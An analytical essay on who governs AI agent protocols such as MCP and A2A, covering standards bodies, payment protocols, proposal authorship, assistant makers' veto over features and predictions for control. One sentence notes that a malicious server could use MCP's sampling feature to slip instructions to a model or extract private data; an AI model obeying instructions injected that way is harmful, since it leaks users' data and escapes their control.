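The IETF already sets some of the rules for AI agents because agent protocols depend on its older standards. Both MCP and A2A can run over HTTP. MCP uses the IETF's OAuth standard to control access, and A2A uses another IETF format to sign Agent Cards. In November 2025, MCP adopted a method for identifying applications from a draft in the IETF's OAuth working group.

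The IETF's most direct work on agents is in a working group called Web Bot Auth, which began in 2025. The group is developing a way for automated visitors to prove to a website who runs them, starting from a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. The IETF also held three sessions on agents at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, but that work was at a much earlier stage. The IETF uses such sessions to find out whether there is enough interest in a problem, and a working group can't start work until the IESG approves its charter.

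At the W3C, most of the work on agents happens in community groups, which can't publish Recommendations. One of them started in 2025 to develop protocols for agents to find and talk to each other across the web. Another, on machine learning, took up WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft. WebMCP lets a web page offer its functions as tools, so an agent in the browser can call "search flights" directly instead of working out which buttons to press. Google released an early version for testing in Chrome in February 2026.

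WebMCP borrows MCP's name and its idea of tools, but the AAIF doesn't control it. A page's tools are useful only if browsers support them, so browser makers have the same implementer veto here as they do over other web features. Two of those companies wrote the proposal.

### Governments and international bodies

The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By October it had supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for comments on agent security. Neither is a standard that anyone can implement. NIST has said it wants to promote both trusted agents and American dominance in the technology.

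The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments, has started developing standards for agents. So has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Large Chinese companies haven't waited for either body's standards. Huawei and Tencent use A2A, and Alibaba pays for a gold membership in the AAIF.

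Bucknall and colleagues warn that standards made through traditional formal processes risk losing out to faster work by industry. Their history of the internet includes an example, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the main rival to the internet's protocols in the 1980s. The International Organization for Standardization developed OSI with a committee that is now the ITU's standardisation arm, and European governments and major computer makers backed it. The committees had to reconcile so many interests that the standards became too complex to implement easily, while the internet's protocols were already running. By the early 1990s, many of the people writing OSI standards were coordinating their work by email over the internet.

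Formal bodies may still have influence despite one failure. The US government didn't write the protocol for encrypted web connections, but it helped make them normal by requiring them on federal websites by the end of 2016. NIST could have a similar influence if agencies start to buy only AI agents that meet its recommendations.

### Who writes the rules for payments?

Payments have attracted the most competing protocols, perhaps because whoever handles a purchase can charge for it.

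| Protocol | Led by | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | April 2025 | Gives an agent a restricted substitute for a card number |
| x402 | Coinbase | May 2025 | Lets software pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | September 2025 | Records proof that the user authorised a purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | September 2025 | Lets people buy from a shop inside an assistant |
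| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | October 2025 | Helps shops tell genuine shopping agents from other bots |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | January 2026 | Structures a purchase from product search to checkout |

These protocols overlap, but not all of them compete. UCP can use AP2 for authorisation, and both can run inside A2A messages. Visa's protocol builds on the same signing method that the IETF's Web Bot Auth group uses. OpenAI's and Google's checkout protocols compete more directly, since a shop would rather support only one.

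A2A lets companies add such features through extensions, which two agents can use if both support them. An extension becomes an official part of the project only if its backers show a working implementation and evidence of interest, and the committee then approves it by majority vote (Agent2Agent). A payment company can therefore build an extension without permission, but it needs the votes of companies such as Google and Microsoft to make it official.

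Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard is meant to help companies decide whether to trust an AI agent they haven't dealt with before, a problem that MCP and A2A mostly don't address. It sets up three public registers on the blockchain, for agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of their work. Its authors came from the crypto companies MetaMask and Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and Google. The registers went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026.

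As an application standard, ERC-8004 didn't need approval from Ethereum's client teams, and nobody can remove its registers from the blockchain. Anyone can publish feedback in them, including an agent's owner posing as a customer, so people who use the scores still have to decide which reviewers to believe. A company that filtered the reviews well could gain much of the influence that the open registers were supposed to spread.

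## What does the record of older bodies predict for agent protocols?

MCP is two years old and A2A is younger, so their history is too short to show who will control them in ten years. The IETF, the W3C, Linux, Python and Ethereum have much longer records, which support five predictions that anyone can check over the next few years.

### A small group will write most of the accepted changes

People at a handful of companies will probably write most of the changes that MCP and A2A accept, because companies with a lot at stake pay for this work and reviewers give more attention to authors they know. Ethereum is the best guide, as it also makes its core changes through a short list of numbered proposals. By 2024, ten people had proposed 68 per cent of the core changes it had implemented.

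There doesn't seem to be a published figure like this for MCP. In late November 2026 the Model Context Protocol index listed 46 proposals that had passed review, without their authors or employers. A sample of ten gives a rough idea. At least one of the eight people now in MCP's core group worked on eight of the ten:

- David Soria Parra, a lead maintainer at Anthropic, wrote or co-wrote four. One was the charter template for working groups, by Soria Parra and Novotny. Another moved proposals into the main repository, and he wrote it with Nick Cooper of OpenAI. According to Model Context Protocol, the core maintainers approved it 8 to 0 in a poll on the chat service Discord.
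- Kurtis Van Gent of Google wrote two.
- Peter Alexander of Anthropic wrote the framework for optional extensions, and Model Context Protocol credits him with several other proposals.
- Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft worked with Luca Chang on an extension for long-running tasks.

Chang had also co-written the original tasks proposal. The tenth, *Formalize Working Groups and Interest Groups in MCP Governance* (tadasant, 2025), came from a contributor without a sponsor.

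The sample over-represents the core group because six of the ten proposals concern the project's own rules, which its leaders would naturally write. The 31 proposals listed in the index as technical standards would be a much better test.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page puts the wider pool at 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations. It also dates the project's first code change to July 2019, five years before MCP existed, so the total evidently includes contributors to older code and may include people who never worked on the specification.

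MCP accepts roughly 30 proposals a year, so even if each had a different author, any ten authors would account for a third of them. A fair test of dominance therefore needs a threshold above that. The prediction fails if the ten most frequent authors account for less than half of the proposals in MCP's two releases planned for 2027, or if the five largest employers supply less than half of the authors.

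Even a good count of proposals would miss some influence. *MCP in 2026* (rajeeja, 2026), a developer's account of building on the protocol, describes the official Python and TypeScript software kits as the practical authority wherever the specification is unclear. The maintainers of those kits can therefore settle unclear points without writing a proposal.

### Assistant makers and cloud companies will hold a veto

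An MCP server can offer any feature in the specification, but the feature works only if the user's assistant supports it. Assistant makers are therefore in much the same position as browser makers on the web.

The clearest example so far is a feature called sampling. Suppose a small company runs a server that summarises contracts. With sampling, the server can send a request to the user's assistant to run the text through the user's own model and return the summary. The company doesn't need an account with a model provider, and the user pays for the work through their own subscription.

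Sampling, which lets a server borrow the assistant's model, was in the first version of MCP in November 2024. A year later the maintainers extended it so that the model could use tools, but few assistants ever supported sampling. In April 2026 Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed retiring it along with roots, which tells a server which folders to work in, and logging, which sends the assistant a server's log messages. He argued that sampling was complicated to build and pointed to its low support. The July 2026 version marked all three features as deprecated, which means that developers should stop building on them.

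In October 2026 the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients* compared what the makers of five developer tools say they support:

| Feature | What it does | Tools whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Lets the model run a server's functions | All five |
| Prompts | Offers the user ready-made requests | All five |
| Resources | Supplies data for the model to read | Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code, Gemini CLI |
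| Roots | Tells a server which folders to use | Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code |
| Elicitation | Lets a server ask the user a question | Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code |
| Sampling | Lets a server borrow the user's model | VS Code |

Documentation can omit a feature that exists, but the site also connected Claude Code to a test server, and Claude Code didn't declare support for sampling. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, had put sampling into the protocol nearly two years earlier. By October the deprecation had given makers a reason not to add sampling, but Van Gent had already reported low support in April.

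The veto explains only part of the table. The maintainers deprecated roots although three of the five tools support it. They added elicitation to the specification in June 2025, and three of the five tools now support it, so assistant makers sometimes follow the specification.

Retiring sampling could also suit companies that sell access to models, because the contract company now has to buy that access itself. But Van Gent also had a neutral reason, which is that a malicious server could use sampling to slip instructions to the model or extract private data. Microsoft sells access to models too, yet its editor, VS Code, is the one tool that supports sampling.

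Large implementers also have a say in how long old features last. At a maintainers' meeting in New York, some of them called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that set a policy for retiring features.

The cloud platforms are likely to matter most for A2A, and the Linux Foundation reported in the protocol's first year that the major ones had built in support for it. A company with enough traffic can also impose a rule of its own without a standards body's approval. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. It did so because some crawlers sent back few visitors for the pages they read, with Anthropic's reading about 73,000 pages for each one.

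The September 2027 release will be the first that can drop sampling altogether. The case that a veto exists would be weaker if server makers persuaded the maintainers to keep sampling and the main assistants then added it. It would take several such successes to settle much.

### Cheap proposals will give reviewers more power

An AI model can draft a plausible proposal in minutes, but someone still has to judge whether it is good. IETF readers already relied partly on authors' names to decide which drafts to open, and they would probably do so more with much more to read.

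Suppose a group can review 20 proposals a week and receives 25, of which 10 come from people the reviewers know. If the reviewers read those first, they have time for 10 of the 15 proposals from strangers, so each stranger has a 67 per cent chance of a review. If AI raises the number of proposals from strangers to 240, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. The reviewers still read every proposal from people they know, so those people go from being 1.5 times as likely as strangers to get a review to 24 times as likely, even if the strangers' best proposals are as good as before.

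Open-source maintainers already report something like this. McGugan, who was drafting a policy on AI contributions in February 2026, wrote that AI-written submissions take much longer to review than to create, and that most seemed to come from a few people, who never replied to comments.

Ghostty, a terminal program, tightened its contribution rules three times in six months, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. In August 2025 it began requiring contributors to say whether they had used AI. In January 2026, after bad submissions had risen roughly tenfold, it banned AI-written changes that didn't address an issue it had already accepted. In February it added a system of vouching for contributors, so its rules now covered who contributors were as well as how they had produced their work.

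The IETF had a long argument about "AI slop" in February 2026. In *AI disclosure* (2026), Brian Carpenter proposed asking authors whether they had used AI and had personally checked the result. John Levine expected the worst offenders to lie, for example because an employer pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. Christian Hopps said that the developers of FRR, a routing program, had decided not to ask, because reviewers judge every change on its quality anyway. Carpenter agreed with that policy for code but wanted disclosure for standards, because they can end up in contracts and patent disputes and the law on who owns an AI's ideas is unclear. The FRR policy works only if a project has enough reviewers to read everything.

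MCP has made proposals harder to submit since it set up its process. When Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs in July 2025 as the way for "anyone" to propose changes, an author started by opening an issue on GitHub. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) switched to pull requests, which are requests to merge a specific change into the repository. A year later, under Model Context Protocol's *Contributing to MCP*, only members of the project's GitHub organisation can open pull requests on the specification, and everyone else has to ask a member to open one. Contributors must disclose any help from AI, and AI agents face limits on when they can open issues and pull requests.

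AI may not have caused all of this. The project said it made the 2025 change to keep each proposal and its discussion in one place. Model Context Protocol (2026) mentioned a steady rise in the number of SEPs but didn't attribute it to AI. Anyone can still attend and speak at working group meetings.

The current process gives reviewers a lot of discretion. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require each proposal to have a working prototype and a sponsor, which is usually a working group and in rare cases the core maintainers. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, and a working group's lead can close a proposal, subject to appeal. Proposals outside the project's roadmap wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The project also announced in November 2026 that it would publish a new version every six months, so a review that runs a week late could delay a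 proposal by another six months.

Linux provides some evidence against the gloomier version of this prediction. The number of first-time contributors to a release more than doubled during 2026, probably with help from AI tools. Large numbers of newcomers can therefore get their work accepted, but they still depend on the same overworked maintainers.

AI could also make review faster. In the invented example, if reviewers trusted AI tools enough to get through 200 proposals a week instead of 20, a stranger's chance would be 79 per cent, higher than before submissions surged. The prediction therefore depends on reviewers still checking proposals themselves, or at least not relying on AI to check strangers' work. The prediction would be wrong if submissions kept rising while first-time authors' share of accepted proposals stayed level or grew.

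### Formal bodies will mostly approve what is already in use

The IETF published the first version of HTTP as an RFC in 1996, when the draft was already in wide use. Netscape, an early browser maker, developed SSL to encrypt web connections, and the IETF took it over, renamed it TLS and published it in 1999. Google likewise developed QUIC before the IETF standardized it. A company with working software can show that its design works, and anyone who wants a different design has to persuade people to switch.

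The pattern already appears in agent protocols. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group started from a draft by company engineers. Similarly, most of the programs that support MCP's Events extension had implemented a draft before the project gave the extension final approval, according to the Model Context Protocol list of client support.

Agent protocols also borrow from other standards. Eight of the 46 proposal titles in MCP's index mention OAuth, OpenID Connect, JSON Schema or OpenTelemetry, all of which are maintained outside the project. Anthropic and its partners needed ways to log users in and describe data, and they mostly used what already existed. Older formal bodies may therefore have more influence on the components of agent protocols than on the protocols themselves. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even OSI, the failed rival to the internet's protocols, left behind the X.509 certificates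 that much of internet security still relies on.

This prediction would be wrong if the IETF, the W3C, the ITU or a national agency designed an agent protocol before any company had deployed a similar one, and the main assistants then adopted it. NIST's work on how agents identify themselves could lead to such a case, though a requirement to use an existing method would fit the prediction.

### The market will replace the leading companies before elections do

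Red Hat and Novell lost their hold on accepting Linux patches without a vote, because other companies needed Linux more and hired the people to work on it. Python holds elections, but the first one mostly chose people who already had influence. In an election, existing members choose among people they know, while a new product can bring in a company they have never dealt with.

Control of agent protocols has so far shifted through hiring, mergers and donations. For example, Den Delimarsky left Microsoft for Anthropic, and IBM merged its own protocol into A2A. Donating MCP, however, shifted very little authority. On the day of the announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025) told contributors that "For MCP little changes" and that the same maintainers would keep making decisions.

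The AAIF's cap on platinum seats could slow the market down, because the eight companies that hold them can keep them even if they stop being important. If a new company comes to lead the market for agents, its influence will probably show up first in widely used software, then in authorship, and only much later on the board.

The first test of the prediction should come in late December 2026, when A2A's committee is due to replace its temporary seats, possibly with elections under the Agent2Agent rules. The prediction would look wrong if elections gave most of the seats to organisations without a large cloud or business software product. It would also be wrong if the same companies still wrote most of the protocols in the mid-2030s after losing their customers to others. The change in Linux took well over a decade, so a year or two without a similar change would mean little.

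### How well does the comparison hold?

Agent protocols differ from the older standards in several ways, and not all of the differences point in the same direction.

The US government paid for much of the research behind the internet, and graduate students designed its first protocol for connecting computers. The IETF had a community before it faced much commercial pressure, and that community wrote rules that companies later had to follow. Companies that had products to sell from the start developed MCP and A2A, and the company behind MCP wrote its rules. This makes the predictions about companies more likely to hold for agent protocols.

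Agent protocols also spread in months. Because of network effects, fast growth can lock in an early design before outsiders have time to object. Web encryption suggests how long a mistake can last. All the technical pieces existed by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. The leaders of a young protocol can still change a lot quickly, though. MCP added a way to bundle messages in March 2025 and removed it three months later.

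Governments took an interest in agent protocols much earlier than they did in the internet's protocols, which had years to spread before most governments paid attention. This gives governments a chance to shape agent protocols, but it could also lead them to endorse whatever is popular in 2026.

The biggest difference may be that AI systems can read documentation and write code. Someone who wanted to leave an older protocol lost touch with everyone who stayed. An AI system might be able to translate between the two. In the earlier example of a fork, leaving paid only if the company's yearly gain *g* exceeded the compatibility it lost, $b(1-f)N$. If translation restores a fraction *a* of that loss and costs *c* a year, leaving pays when

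$$g > b(1-f)(1-a)N + c$$

In the version of the example with 100,000 users, the company stayed because leaving would have lost it 800,000 dollars in compatibility to gain 50,000. If translation restores 95 per cent of the benefit, the loss falls to 40,000 dollars, and leaving is worthwhile if translation costs less than 10,000 dollars a year.

That would weaken the leaders' hold considerably, but it may not happen so neatly. Translation can fix a mismatch in formats, but it can't make a bank accept a login from an agent it doesn't recognise, or make an assistant maker let its product connect to a rival's tools. The complaint about "corrosive tech debt" came from large implementers in 2026, when they presumably had excellent coding models. If supporting several versions of one protocol still bothers them, supporting several protocols will take work too. A popular assistant that worked equally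 well with servers built for MCP and for a direct competitor would be a good sign that lock-in had weakened.

### What could break the pattern?

Even if all five predictions hold, some people will have very little say. MCP's maintainers started a working group on file transfers because the request kept coming up in discussions with customers. That is a sensible way to learn what people need, but it works best for organisations large enough to have those discussions. Someone who uses an assistant at home has no obvious way to raise a problem, and a country without a large AI company may have nobody in the core group.

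China or another large market could require its own protocol. Huawei and Tencent currently use A2A, which is evidence against a split. The clearest warning of one would be a Chinese rule that A2A couldn't satisfy. A split would end any one group's worldwide dominance, but would probably create a smaller dominant group in each region. Small firms that sell abroad would have to support both protocols. Countries without large AI companies would have to choose one or pay to support both, having had little part in writing either.

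Government mandates can work quickly. On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET, the US defence network from which the internet grew, turned off its old protocol in favour of TCP/IP. A private body can do the same if everyone needs its approval, as payment card companies did when they made encryption compulsory for online payments long before most websites used it. Mandates to use OSI faded away in the United States and Europe, so mandates have a better record when they require something that already works. A mandate could give users more protection than they would win in a working group, for instance by requiring agents to ask before spending money. The cost of compliance would burden small firms most, while large companies can afford to comment on every draft of the rule. The rule would also affect people in other countries if companies built one version for everyone.

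A competition regulator could order a dominant assistant maker to support rivals' tools on equal terms, much as the UK's competition authority obtained binding commitments from Google over its browser. That would directly weaken the implementer veto. But competitors with lawyers are the most likely to bring a case, and the remedy tends to fit their complaint. They might win equal access to data, for example, even if users want less tracking. A small country could also struggle to enforce an order, because the assistant maker might find it cheaper to leave than to comply.

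**Open-weight models with their own clients.** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If enough people used these models through independent assistants, the assistants could support whatever features their makers liked. For example, one could bring back sampling, so that a small server maker wouldn't have to pay for a model. This would probably most help small firms, and countries that have engineers but no large AI company. It would do less for people who can't set up or run such a system, and they would still depend on whoever trained the model.

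Mozilla opposed copy protection but added it to Firefox anyway to keep its users, which shows the limits of independence. Shops and banks could put independent assistants in a similar position by accepting only the agents they recognise, and whoever kept the list of those agents would then have a veto over which assistants could be used.
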